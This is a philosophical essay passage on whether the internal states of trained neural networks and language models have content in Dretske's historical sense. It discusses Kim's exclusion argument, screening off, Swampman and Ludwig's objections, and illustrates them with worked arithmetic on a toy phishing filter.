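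Human beliefs can be more specific still. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but did not believe this of his mother, though they were the same woman. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's proto-beliefs are poor models of such beliefs, but they accept the historical half of his account. Explaining why one hungry bird avoids viceroys when another of its species doesn't "requires more than circuitry", they say, because the explanation has to include each bird's past and the surroundings in which it learned. They leave open whether the notion of representation will be of any use in explaining animal behavior.

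### What a language model's states could be about

Unlike the rat, which sees the light, a language model gets only text, so it isn't obvious that training could connect any of its states to uranium or rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that it can. The name comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word using only other Chinese words. A similar worry applies to language models, though they work with vectors, which are lists of numbers.

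The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for a state to be about something outside language. The state must have the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. These conditions correspond roughly to Dretske's indication and recruitment.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people wrote the training text and that the world affected what they wrote. This connection is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) observes that a model's words might also inherit their connection to the world from the people who used them before. Even if the word "uranium" in a model's answer inherits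 its connection this way, that doesn't show that any activation inside the model is about uranium.

The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning to meet it. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. The training program then changes the weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. This selects internal states that help produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. A state selected this way can also misrepresent. A model that sometimes invents facts could still have states whose function is to track facts, just as a heart that pumps blood badly still has the function of pumping it.

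This is the same kind of argument as the one about feature *a*, and it has the same weakness, which is that the judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If they share a mistaken belief about uranium, fine-tuning favors states that match the mistake. But if the judges are mostly right, the facts still influence the weights through them, much as they do through mostly accurate labelers. The weakness therefore makes it harder to say exactly what a state represents, but it doesn't show that the state represents nothing.

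The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is too marginal a procedure to determine whether a model's states have content, because pretraining accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system's output is has nothing to do with whether its states have content, since simple animals have states with content and do nothing impressive. The reply seems right, but the objection can take another form. If pretraining had already produced a state and given it control over the output, and fine-tuning merely left it in place, it is less clear that fine-tuning recruited the state in Dretske's sense.

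Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about pretraining would help here, though they make it more cautiously. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in written records of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. It developed activations that correspond to whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers altered these activations so that a disc changed sides, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Tracking the board helped the network predict legal moves, which is plausibly why training produced those activations. Ordinary text lacks the strict rules of a board game, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited domains.

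In a Brains Blog post about their published paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière still call fine-tuning their most straightforward argument. They add that some newer models learn to control robots from images, language and records of movement together, so training can select states because they help an action succeed. They also suggest that a model's states might have content that matches no human concept, because its training is so unlike human learning. In a comment, Wojciech Kryszak asked how this differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which people also tune until it works. One difference is that an engineer who tunes a controller usually knows what each setting does, whereas nobody chose the activations in Othello-GPT. But people chose the goal in both cases, so the difference will seem too small to anyone who thinks real content requires a function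 free of human purposes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters but considers the problem unsolved.

One could also ignore training and say that a state represents whatever it needs to represent for the job people now use the model to do. An engineer studying how a component contributes to that job might well prefer this account. It would serve Dretske's purposes poorly, because a job that a state acquired last week can't explain why training connected the state to the output a year ago.

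Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their view makes content depend on history. If a network's random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained model, none of its states would be about anything, at least until someone trained it further. They also imagine a model that reaches a fine-tuned model's exact weights through pretraining alone. Its states could have whatever content pretraining can provide, but not the content that the other model's states get from fine-tuning. Given the same text, the two models would still assign the same probability to each possible next word.

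## Whether present physical causes leave history nothing to explain

If models with the same weights behave alike no matter how they got those weights, a model's history may seem to have nothing left to explain. Philosophers have long argued over a similar problem about people. The present state of someone's brain seems enough to move her arm, whatever that state means and however she came to have it. Jaegwon Kim made the best-known version of this argument and directed it at Dretske, among others.

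### Kim's exclusion argument

In *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, first published in 1991, Kim says Dretske starts from the view that reasons explain behavior by causing it. The difficulty is explaining how they could cause it. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's claim in that paper that any single event can have "at most one complete and independent causal explanation". If every physical event has a physical cause, "how is a mental cause also possible?"

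The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* presents the philosopher Stephen Yablo's version of the argument, which, slightly simplified, has three premises.

1. *Closure.* Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. *Exclusion.* If one property of a cause is sufficient for an effect, no other property is causally relevant to that effect, unless the effect is overdetermined.
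3. *Distinctness.* Mental properties, such as having a certain content, are not the same as the physical properties that are sufficient for behavior.

It follows that mental properties are not causally relevant to behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls closure "the completeness of the physical." An effect is overdetermined when two independent causes were each enough to produce it, as when two sparks reach the same gas leak at once. That happens occasionally, but hardly anyone thinks that every human action has two sufficient causes.

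Vicente (2002), in *The Dual Explanandum Strategy*, combines closure and exclusion with the assumption that mental events change the physical world, and concludes that mental events are physical events. So given closure and exclusion, either content has no physical effects or it is the same thing as some physical property. Dretske can't identify content with a present physical property of a brain state, because he defines content by the state's history.

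Exclusion is the premise that most needs defending. *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016) quotes Kim's reasoning about a person's climbing. Kim argued that if a physiological event was sufficient for the climbing, the climbing should have occurred "whether or not any other event occurred", so the climber's belief and desire were unnecessary. Kim also appealed to simplicity, and called more than one complete explanation of an event "excess baggage".

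According to Moore, Kim at first excluded only explanations independent of the complete physical one, and in 1984 he still allowed mental causes that depended on physical causes. By 2005 he had rejected dependent causes too, calling talk of them "a gimmick with no meaning". He never made the same change for explanations, though Moore thinks he should have. The philosopher Lee McIntyre reads Kim's articles from the late 1980s as already allowing only one genuine explanation wherever the mental depends on the physical.

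In the email filter, an activation's value, together with the other activations and the weights, is enough to determine the score. Representing fraudulent links is a different property from having the value 0.5. So by exclusion, what the activation represents is irrelevant to the score.

### Whether there are two things to explain

*It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) quotes a 1990 paper in which Dretske says that an otherwise identical event without the meaning "will have exactly the same effects". He thought that meaning instead explains why events of one type in an animal cause events of another type. Lalor gives the example of two women running, one from a charging rhino and the other to win an Olympic race. Their legs might move in exactly the same way, but different histories would explain why their internal states make them run.

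Kim's principle allows only one complete explanation for each event, but it seems to leave room for both the physical explanation of M and Dretske's explanation of why C causes M, because they explain different things.

However, the connection also has a complete physical explanation. In the three-unit network after two steps of training, the input 5 produces a hidden activation of about 1.66 and an output of about 0.68. The present explanation for why this activation produces this output is that the second weight is about 0.41, and 1.66 × 0.41 is about 0.68. The historical explanation is that the weight started at 0.3, the first training step added 0.0425, and the second added about 0.069. We can calculate both increases from the example and the loss. We can give both explanations without saying what the activation represents.

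Brains presumably work the same way, with chemical changes at synapses in place of weight updates. This supports Ludwig's objection that neurophysiology can answer both of Dretske's questions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim put the point as a dilemma in which either some behavior has an irreducibly mental cause and closure is false, or no behavior does and the exclusion problem comes back.

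Other philosophers divide the explananda differently and run into similar trouble. On one proposal, when you hail a cab, a physical property of your belief explains the exact movement of your arm, while the belief's content explains why the movement was a cab-hailing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the movement is enough to make it a hailing, so the hailing seems to have been produced twice, once by the content and once by the physical property. Vicente concludes that, in general, a second explanandum helps only if no physical condition is sufficient for it. He leaves out Dretske's view because he reads Dretske as saying that mental properties are themselves physical but extrinsic, meaning they depend on things outside the state that has them. Vicente's condition is still a problem for Dretske, because the weights are sufficient for C to cause M.

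The dispute hasn't ended. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, conclude that no standard version of the two-explananda reply entirely succeeds. They also argue that Kim can keep his principle only by giving up his criticism of nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Maestrello (2013), in *An Argument for a Quasi-Dretskian Approach to Causal Explanation*, finds flaws in Dretske's theory but considers it valuable for explaining certain events. Pacherie, in *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions*, uses Dretske's distinction to argue that physical and mental explanations may complement each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanatory Epiphenomenalism* adds that even if reasons have their own explanandum, that alone would not make explanations in terms of reasons causal.

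Asking a different question doesn't protect content from exclusion if that question also has a physical answer. Ludwig reports that Dretske, replying to critics in 1991, admitted that he had not clearly separated two problems: how there can be a psychological explanation as well as a physical one, and how content can matter to behavior if it depends on things outside the brain. Dretske agreed that his account mainly addressed the second. It does better there, because things outside the brain affect the brain during learning.

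### What the weights screen off

For a network, we can state exactly how little the past adds to the present. One fact screens off another if, once we know the first, the second adds nothing to the probability of the outcome. In a trained network, the input and the weights screen off the history:

*P(output | input, weights, history) = P(output | input, weights)*

"History" covers everything about how the network got its weights. "Input" must include everything the network receives, such as a system prompt and any activations saved from it, and "weights" includes the program that determines how the network uses them. The equation also holds for a language model that draws its words at random, because it concerns the probabilities rather than the word drawn.

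Training can therefore affect the output only through the weights, and someone who has the weights and the input can't improve a prediction of the output by learning about the training data. In practice, a person who can't work through billions of multiplications may learn a lot from the training data, but only because she hasn't fully used the information in the weights.

It doesn't follow that training is not a cause of the output. Consider the two-feature filter, with feature *a* for a jumbled link, and suppose that it flags any message to which it gives a probability above 0.7. If *a* matched 90% of the labels and training continued until the weights settled, a message with a jumbled link gets 0.9 and a flag. If *a* matched only half of the labels, the same message gets 0.5 and no flag. So

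- P(flag | jumbled link, *a* matched 90% of labels) = 1
- P(flag | jumbled link, *a* matched 50% of labels) = 0

Here the probability of a flag depends entirely on the training history. Once we add that the weight for *a* is 4.4 and the bias is −2.2, the probability is 1 whatever the history was, but only because the weights already contain the effect of the training.

If screening off were enough to show that something is not a cause, it would also rule out the message, because in any chain of causes a complete description of a later stage screens off the earlier ones. In the three-unit network, the output is the hidden activation times the second weight. Once we know these two numbers, knowing the input doesn't help us predict the output. An input of 5 with a first weight of 0.33 and an input of 10 with a first weight of 0.165 both produce a hidden activation of 1.65, so with the same second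 weight they produce the same output. We still count the input as a cause of the output.

Kim's argument doesn't require the mistaken conclusion either. In a passage that Moore quotes, he wrote that no event can have more than one sufficient cause "occurring at any given time". Training and the message's arrival happened at different times, so his principle allows both to be causes of the flag. For the same reason, it allows the installer's wiring to be a cause of what the thermostat does.

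His target is two properties of the same event, for which screening off is a more serious worry. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gus decides to turn on a light and flips the switch. If the event in his brain had had all the same physical properties but had not been that decision, it seems that he would still have flipped the switch, so the physical properties screen off the mental one. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer granted this but argued that the mental property also screens off the physical ones. If the event had been the same decision with different physical properties, Gus would still have flipped the switch, other things being equal. They concluded that the test is too demanding, since it would make the physical properties irrelevant too. Louise Antony replied that this second claim fails on the theory they were defending, Donald Davidson's, which denies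 that there are strict laws about the mental. On that theory, she argued, we can't say what the decision would have caused if its physical properties had been different.

Researchers could try something like the reverse test on networks by training two filters on the same emails from different random starting weights. The activations would have different values in the two filters, but both filters would probably give messages with jumbled links a high score. In that limited sense, how a state was trained predicts its effect whatever the exact numbers are. But if an engineer then set the weights leading out of that state to zero, the state would have the same history and no effect on the score. No change to the history could alter the score if the input and all the weights stayed the same. So for networks, Antony seems to be right that screening off isn't symmetrical, although the reason has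 nothing to do with laws about the mental.

### Filters with equal weights and different histories

The two-feature filter gets a weight of 0.2 for jumbled links after one training step on 100 messages. Suppose an engineer writes a second filter and types in 0.2 because she needs some number to test the program. A third filter gets its weight from a copy of the first filter's file. All three give a message with a jumbled link a probability of about 0.55.

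| | Learned weight | Typed weight | Copied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for a jumbled link | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Structuring cause | One training step | An engineer's typing | The original's training and the copying |
| What the weight would have been if the feature had matched half the labels | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Does the state have content, for Dretske? | Yes, on a loose definition of indication | No | Unclear |

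The filters respond identically to any email, but their weights depended on different things. The correlation between jumbled links and phishing helps explain the learned weight and the copied one, but not the typed one.

If the engineer had chosen 0.2 because she had read that jumbled links are often fraudulent, the typed weight would depend on the correlation through her beliefs. The filter's state would then have a function because somebody gave it one, like the metal strip in a thermostat.

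Dretske wrote about learning within one animal, so his account does not easily cover copying. Nothing recruited the state in the copied filter, because the file already contained the connection. Still, it seems more sensible to say that a copy keeps whatever content the original had, because the copied weight depended on the same correlation. A strict reader might say that only the original has content, but then almost no model in use would have states with content, since the public normally uses copies of weights that developers trained on other machines.

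The typed filter resembles Davidson's Swampman. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) retells the thought experiment, in which lightning hits a swamp and by pure chance creates an exact physical copy of a man. The copy behaves like an ordinary person, but he has never learned anything and has no ancestors. The question is whether his thoughts are about anything.

Lalor reports that, on Dretske's account, even molecularly identical organisms can differ in why their states have the effects they do. If Swampman jumps out of the way of a car, physiology explains the movement exactly as it would for the man he duplicates. But the structuring cause is the bolt of lightning that created Swampman, whereas in the ordinary man it was presumably a childhood in which certain sights went with danger. Dretske can therefore explain why two people who move identically might need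 different explanations, but he has to deny that Swampman jumped because he believed a car was coming.

Ludwig finds this kind of consequence implausible. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what that person did by citing reasons. Ludwig thinks this shows that when we ordinarily ask why someone acted, we aren't asking for facts about learning. For philosophers who think five minutes is too short to have thoughts, he changes it to thirty years and stipulates only that the person didn't acquire any dispositions through recruitment.

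The example is persuasive about people, especially if you imagine yourself as the person. It is weaker evidence about networks, because few of us feel sure that a filter has beliefs. An engineer would readily explain the typed filter's score by the jumbled link, but that explanation cites the trigger and the weight, and Dretske does not object to it.

Landau and Keren think Swampman is especially relevant to AI. Language models did not evolve biologically, so a theory that bases content only on evolution will have trouble explaining theirs. They turn to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman would have no settled content when he first appeared. His states could acquire it later, as he interacted with his surroundings, learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. On Shea's view, functions can also come from learning or design.

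Dretske already allows learning within one lifetime, so a trained network's lack of ancestors is not a problem for him. Shea's view would help more with the filter whose weight the engineer typed in. If a company found that the filter caught fraud and kept using it for that reason, the filter's state might come to have the function of detecting fraud, even though its weight never changed. That would help explain why the company still uses a weight of 0.2 a year later, but not why the engineer typed 0.2.

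Swampman is also much less likely than the typed filter. An engineer can hit on a single useful weight by luck, but not on 405 billion of them. Lalor describes a related argument by Colin Allen. A counterfeit $20 bill buys as much as a genuine one, but arguably only because most bills are genuine. Similarly, Allen argued, one brain state could do its job without content, but it doesn't follow that all of them could. Lalor doubts that this argument works for most mental states. It seems quite plausible for large networks, since any set of weights that works as well as a trained model's will almost certainly have come from training, directly or by copying.

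### Whether content adds anything to the record of updates

Suppose the developers of the two-feature filter kept every message and label, the starting weights and each update. Anyone could recalculate the final weights from this record. Since training is a cause of the output, Dretske still has to answer whether we gain anything by adding that jumbled links indicated phishing.

One of the best replies comes from interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward has done most to develop. On this view, a cause is something we could have changed in order to change the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his 2008 work among the attempts to show that higher-level explanations can stand on their own. For the filter, we can ask which changes to the training messages would have changed the weight.

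In the training data, 45 of the 50 phishing messages and 5 of the 50 genuine ones had a jumbled link. If the links had been in a different 45 and a different 5, the contributions of individual messages would have changed, because a message without a link contributes nothing, but the first update would still have been 0.2. The links can be distributed in more than four trillion ways with these totals, and all of them give 0.2. If 25 messages of each kind had contained a jumbled link, the update would have been zero. So the weight depended on the correlation, regardless of which messages produced it.

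The full record contains enough to determine the weight, but it doesn't show which details mattered. Someone who knows the correlation can say what would have happened with different emails. The details matter a little more when a program updates the weights after every message, because the order of the messages then slightly affects the result. The correlation still explains why the weight came out near a certain value, but only the record explains its exact value.

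A critic could reply that we can't change the correlation without changing some of the messages. Perhaps the messages alone determine the weight, and the correlation makes no further difference once every message and label is held fixed. The same test raised a problem for Gus's decision, but it seems unfair here. The correlation consists of facts about the messages, so nobody could vary it while keeping all of them the same. We can, however, vary the messages while keeping the correlation the same, and then the weight stays at 0.2.

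The interventionist reply therefore works well for the correlation between links and labels, but it is harder to say whether it works for content. Imagine two companies whose filters register only jumbled links and arrival times. The label 1 means phishing at the first company and an advertisement for gambling at the second, where gambling firms use jumbled links as often as phishers do at the first. If the counts are the same, both filters get the same weights through the same updates. But if the content of a filter's state includes what the labels were about, one filter's state represents phishing and the other's represents gambling.

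This case is a version of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the stuff people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person on Earth and his twin reach for a glass in exactly the same way, although one is thinking about water and the other about something else. Under a test the encyclopedia gives, a property is causally relevant only if the effect would not have occurred without it. The difference between the twins' thoughts fails this test, and so does the difference between phishing and gambling if the effect is today's score.

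The two filters still depended on different things. If phishers had used tidy addresses, the first company's filter would have had no weight for jumbled links, but the second company's filter would have been the same. We can't learn this from the record of numbers. It has a 1 beside 45 of the messages with jumbled links, and to learn why, we have to know what the labelers were looking for and what people were sending. Fraud is still a cause of the weights, even though the labels screen it off from the updates, just as the weights screen off the updates from the output.

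That gives Dretske much of what he wanted, because facts about fraud belong in a full explanation of why jumbled links raise the score. But it doesn't yet show that content is a cause. Fraud and its correlation with jumbled links existed before the connection did, whereas on Dretske's account a state acquires content only by being recruited, which Ludwig argues is too late for the content to have caused the connection.

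Ludwig's own solution to the exclusion problem is to stop looking for an explanation that is independent of physics. He asks why his computer doesn't sink through his desk. One answer is that the desk is solid, and another describes electrostatic forces at the surfaces of the desk and the computer. These answers don't compete, because the desk's microstructure explains its solidity. He argues that explanations by reasons should depend on neurophysiology in a similar way, but he leaves open what kind of dependence would be enough and whether reasons have it.

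The size of the first update follows from how often the feature matches the labels, because the update is the sum of each message's contribution. The explanation by correlation is therefore not independent of the explanation by arithmetic, and Kim's original principle allows both because it excluded only independent explanations. Nobody can yet show how the corresponding dependence works for a human belief and the neurons involved.

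Moore would still object. On his stronger principle, a complete physical explanation makes even dependent explanations unnecessary, so an account of how neural connections change during sleep would replace the explanation that the sleeper was tired. (He thinks mental explanations survive if nonreductive physicalism is true, but not if mental properties are identical to physical ones.) Applied to the filter without that exception, the principle would rule out explaining the flag by the correlation. It would also rule out explaining it by the weights and activations, since the voltages in the computer's chips are sufficient for the flag. Explanations that cite the solidity of Ludwig's desk would be ruled out for the same reason.

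The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same worry about exclusion arises for any property that different physical systems can share, including those of biology and geology. Lynne Rudder Baker took this as a reason to reject the assumptions behind the argument, including closure. Antony and Kim replied that the success of ordinary explanations is what needs explaining. Giving up closure would be odd in the case of a filter, because nobody suspects a gap in the arithmetic. It seems better to give up the stronger form of exclusion, because that form would leave engineers unable to say that a filter flags jumbled links because so many of them came with fraud.

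## Whether content is acquired too late to explain behavior

Jumbled links were correlated with fraud before anyone trained the filter, so an engineer can cite that correlation to explain the filter's weights. Content is harder to cite this way because, on Dretske's account, a state has no content until learning gives it control over something. If C gets its content by coming to cause M, that content can't explain why C came to cause M.

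In the two-feature filter, the state that registers jumbled links had no influence on the score until the first training step raised the weight for those links from zero to 0.2, so it could not have acquired a function before then. Everything that determined the 0.2 was in place while the state had no content.

Content comes before the flags the finished filter raises today. But Dretske wanted content to explain the connection between C and M. If he had used it to explain today's flag instead, he would have had to answer Kim's exclusion argument again.

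Bernache (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, raises the same worry about output theories, which hold that what a state represents depends on its effects in the system rather than on its causes, as input theories hold. Bernache accepts that output theorists may have found states that represent things, but objects that the representing looks like a by-product of processes that were already working without it.

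Bernache counts Dretske as an input theorist based on his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which held that a state's content depends only on where its information came from. Such content is acquired early enough to explain behavior, but this view leaves unexplained how a state's effects come to suit what the state represents. Dretske's 1988 account of recruitment explains this, since learning gives C control over M because of what C indicates. But recruitment also makes content depend on what C does, so Bernache's argument seems to apply to the later theory.

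### Ludwig's argument and dilemma

Ludwig thinks the trouble goes deeper than timing, because content as Dretske defined it has the wrong form to explain why C causes M. He restates the definition roughly like this, with F for the condition that C indicates:

*C represents F if and only if C causes some bodily movement because C indicated F.*

He leaves out the word "recruited" because it already hints at an explanation. Now suppose someone asks why C causes M, and Dretske answers that C represents F. If we put the definition in place of "C represents F", the answer becomes

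*C causes M because (C causes some bodily movement because C indicated F).*

One fault is that "some bodily movement" might not be M. Ludwig's main argument, slightly condensed, is about the part in parentheses.

1. Whatever explains why C causes M also explains why C causes some bodily movement.
2. On Dretske's account, C causes M because (C causes some bodily movement because C indicated F).
3. So C causes some bodily movement because (C causes some bodily movement because C indicated F).
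4. If step 3 is true, the part in parentheses is true too. In that case, what explains why C causes some bodily movement is that C indicated F.
5. But then the whole fact in parentheses doesn't explain it, so step 3 is false.

Ludwig argues that Dretske has confused two levels of fact. If a short circuit burned down a house, the short circuit explains the fire. It is also a fact that the short circuit explains the fire, but that second fact didn't cause the fire.

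Step 1 is open to doubt. If someone chose a red car because she likes red, her preference explains why the car she bought is red, but not why she bought a car. Dretske's definition of a structuring cause involves a similar contrast, since it concerns why C causes M rather than something else. He could therefore deny step 1 and avoid the contradiction, but this wouldn't help him much, because the diagnosis applies equally to step 2, and C would still have had no content when it began to cause M.

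Dretske could also drop the explanation from the definition and say that C represents F whenever C indicated F. Content would then exist before recruitment and could help to explain it. But Ludwig points out that anything that has lasted for any length of time has indicated something, usually many things. A wide tree ring would represent a year of vigorous growth. In the filter, the state that registers whether a message arrived before noon would represent the time of day, even though training never gave it any weight. Dretske must therefore accept either that content has the wrong form to explain behavior or that nearly everything has content.

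Dretske's 1981 theory suggests a way to make the second option less absurd. It counts a state as a belief only if the state's content helped to determine the system's output. By that rule, a tree ring could have content without being a belief, and so could the filter's state for arrival times. Error is still a problem, because indication in Dretske's strict sense existed early enough to explain the connection but can't be mistaken, and the property that can be mistaken came later.

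Bernache discusses an argument by Robert Cummins and his collaborators that a state can have content which the system doesn't yet exploit. The argument starts from neural network models of the brain, in which learning adjusts the weights until the network responds properly to patterns in its input. Cummins and his collaborators argue that if the patterns had no content until the network had learned to use them, its early responses would not be errors, and there would be no reason to change the weights in one direction rather than another.

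The filter's weights can change for a simpler reason. If its output for a phishing message falls short of the label, that shortfall is enough for the training program to raise the weight of any feature in the message. The error is in the filter's output, measured against a label that a person supplied. The calculation doesn't require the state for jumbled links to represent anything. Bernache similarly denies that errors early in training prove that content is already present, citing Frances Egan's point that we decide what counts as success at a task before we have any theory of how a system performs it.

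### Dretske's pointer reply

Dretske answered Ludwig at a 1991 meeting of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology, in a comment on an earlier version of the paper. According to Ludwig, he said that content can be relevant to an explanation without being a property of the structuring cause. When we cite what C represents, we point to earlier facts about what C indicated during learning, and those facts were the causes.

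Some everyday explanations work this way. A doctor might tell a patient that his skin is red because it is sunburned. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so the patient learns from the diagnosis that the sun was responsible, but being a sunburn isn't a second cause of the redness.

Ludwig finds the reply implausible. If it is right, reasons are not causally relevant to behavior, either as structuring causes or in any other way, but Dretske set out to show that they are. Ludwig also finds it mysterious that we should appeal to content at all if it only points, since we could cite what C used to indicate instead.

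The sunburn example partly answers the second complaint. An engineer who inherits a filter without its training data may have no record of which features matched which labels. If a colleague who has seen the data tells her that a certain state represents phishing, in Dretske's sense, she learns that the state gained its influence because it was correlated with phishing. But she could easily be misled if the colleague only tested the finished filter and noticed that the state is active for fraudulent messages. Someone might have set the weight by hand, in which case the state's influence didn't come from learning.

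The first complaint seems right, and it undermines Dretske's reasons for defining content by history. Ludwig notes that the only reason Dretske gave in *Explaining Behavior* for thinking content depends on outside relations is that it must if it is to explain behavior. If content only points to something else that explains behavior, he needs another reason. Dretske didn't abandon the project, however, and in his 2004 paper he still applied the distinction between triggering and structuring causes to facts about representation.

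Lynne Rudder Baker also rejected Dretske's account, but she went on to question the standard he was trying to meet. Baker (1991), in *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief*, examined the role of beliefs in his theory, and she returned to the theory in *Content and causation*, a chapter of her 1995 book *Explaining Attitudes*. The book argues against what she calls the Standard View. Supporters of this view who accept that beliefs exist take them to be internal states suited to causal explanation. Since we identify beliefs by their content, these philosophers have to assign content to brain states in a way that lets the content explain something. Baker considers attempts by William Lycan, Jerry Fodor and Dretske, and finds technical difficulties in each that "seem insoluble".

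In *How beliefs explain*, a later chapter of the book, Baker argues that the usual metaphysical restrictions on causal explanation are too strict because they would rule out many explanations outside psychology that people accept and use successfully. She proposes a different test. Dretske was among the critics she later answered in *Practical realism defended* (2001).

A more lenient standard could well allow content to explain today's flag, because the content exists by the time the message arrives. It is harder to see how leniency could allow content to explain the first 0.2 of the weight. Even people with lenient standards for causal explanation don't usually explain an event by something that came about only because of it.

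### What the training data contributed

In *The structuring causes of behavior*, Hofmann and Schulte (2014) first argue that if facts about meaning are to be structuring causes, Dretske has to distinguish meanings much more finely than people ordinarily would. They then argue that even facts about these finely divided meanings are not structuring causes, because facts about information, which make up only part of facts about meaning, are better candidates. Finally, they reject facts about information too, and argue that the structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, that is, facts about two properties occurring together.

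Meanings could multiply if a state's meaning has to account for exactly how training connected the state to the output. A filter trained on accurate labels gets a first update of 0.2, but one with a tenth of its labels wrong gets only 0.16, so the states in these two filters would need different meanings. Most people would say that both states represent the same thing and that one filter had a more careless labeler.

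The filter also shows the difference between information and co-instantiation, because the program responds only to what occurred together in the messages it received. Suppose that in email generally, jumbled links are no more common in phishing than in genuine messages. But the developers happened to collect their phishing messages from a single gang that liked such links, so their 100 messages have the usual counts of 45 and 5. The first update is still 0.2, although a jumbled link carries no information about phishing in general. If instead jumbled links are a good sign of phishing generally but the sample has 25 in each group, the update is zero.

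This supports Hofmann and Schulte's last step, but the wider facts are still relevant. When developers draw a fair sample, they get counts like 45 and 5 because jumbled links and phishing go together in email generally. The wider correlation is then a cause of the counts, which are in turn a cause of the weight. Content can't regain a role in the same way, because the counts were fixed before the state had any content.

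### Whether "it represents phishing" adds anything

After training, an engineer studying the state for jumbled links could say that it represents phishing, or only that it correlated with phishing labels during training. On Dretske's account, the first claim is stronger. Suppose that a third feature, the word "verify", appeared in exactly the same messages as the jumbled links, but the developers had fixed its weight at zero before training. Both features would correlate with the labels equally well, but only the state for jumbled links would gain any control over the score, so only that state could represent phishing.

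The first description also sets a standard for what counts as a mistake. If the state represents phishing and becomes active for an honest shop's message, it has misrepresented the message as phishing. A past correlation can have exceptions, but the correlation alone doesn't make them errors.

But neither addition helps explain why the weight is what it is. Saying that training gave the state control is another way of saying that the state has the weight, which is what the engineer wants explained. The standard for mistakes comes with the function, after the first update. Ludwig's substitution turns "a jumbled link raises the score because its state represents phishing" into "a jumbled link raises the score because the state gained influence because it matched the labels", where only the match with the labels is explanatory.

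It is less clear whether the standard for mistakes explains something else. Bernache describes a dispute about this between Egan and Nicholas Shea, whose theory also ties content to a system's successes. Egan holds that once we have stated how internal states correlate with the world and with outcomes, calling them representations is a convenient gloss that adds nothing essential. Shea replies that calling them representations helps us understand why some outcomes count as successes and others don't. Bernache thinks Egan is right on this point. Egan is probably right about the filter, since the company that bought it already counts a flag on an honest message as a failure without needing a theory of the filter's internal states.

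Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, relies on Pylyshyn's Razor, named after the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Under this rule, if we can remove content from an explanation without losing explanatory power, we should. The engineer should therefore leave "represents phishing" out of her explanation of the weight. Knoll adds that a state may have content even where that content explains nothing, so the razor doesn't prove that the filter's state represents nothing.

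Knoll doesn't think the razor removes content everywhere. He argues that early stages of perception can work as computations over states without content, but that content is needed to explain some other processes, in which anything else a person believes might matter. By that test, explaining a filter that multiplies two features by fixed weights doesn't require content. A language model whose verdict on an email changes because of a remark several pages earlier may be a better candidate for an explanation that uses content, though Knoll wrote about human cognition.

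### When training continues

Later training might seem to solve the problem of order. Once the first step has given the state its content, that content precedes every later step, so it could at least explain why the connection grew or lasted.

The trained filter acquires its content before the second step, but the content makes no difference to that step. After the first step, the filter gives messages with jumbled links a probability of about 0.55 of being phishing. Over the same 100 messages, the 45 phishing messages with such links now contribute about 20.3 to the update and the 5 genuine ones about −2.7, which raises the weight by about 0.175. On Dretske's account, the state of the filter with the typed weight of 0.2 has no content, but its second step uses the same weight, messages and labels, so it also adds 0.175.

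The same holds when further training merely keeps a connection in place. Suppose the weight for jumbled links has settled at 4.4 and the bias at −2.2, and the developers train the filter again on new messages. The result depends on what those messages contain.

| New messages | Effect on the weight of 4.4 in one step |
|---|---|
| No jumbled links | None, because an absent feature contributes nothing |
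| Jumbled links in 45 of 50 phishing and 5 of 50 genuine messages | None, because contributions of 4.5 and −4.5 cancel |
| Jumbled links in 25 of 50 phishing and 25 of 50 genuine messages | Falls by 0.2, because contributions of 2.5 and −22.5 leave −20 |

In the first case, the weight lasts only because nothing changes it. Some training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a decay of 1% per step and no jumbled links in the new messages, a weight of 4.4 would fall to about 1.6 after 100 steps.

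The second case is the interesting one for Dretske. The connection survives because jumbled links still correlate with phishing. If they had stopped, the weight would have started to fall, as in the third case. The continuing correlation is therefore part of the structuring cause of any flag the filter raises afterwards. But the correlation in the new messages sustains the connection whether or not the state had content beforehand. If an engineer had typed in 4.4 and −2.2, the contributions would have canceled in the same way.

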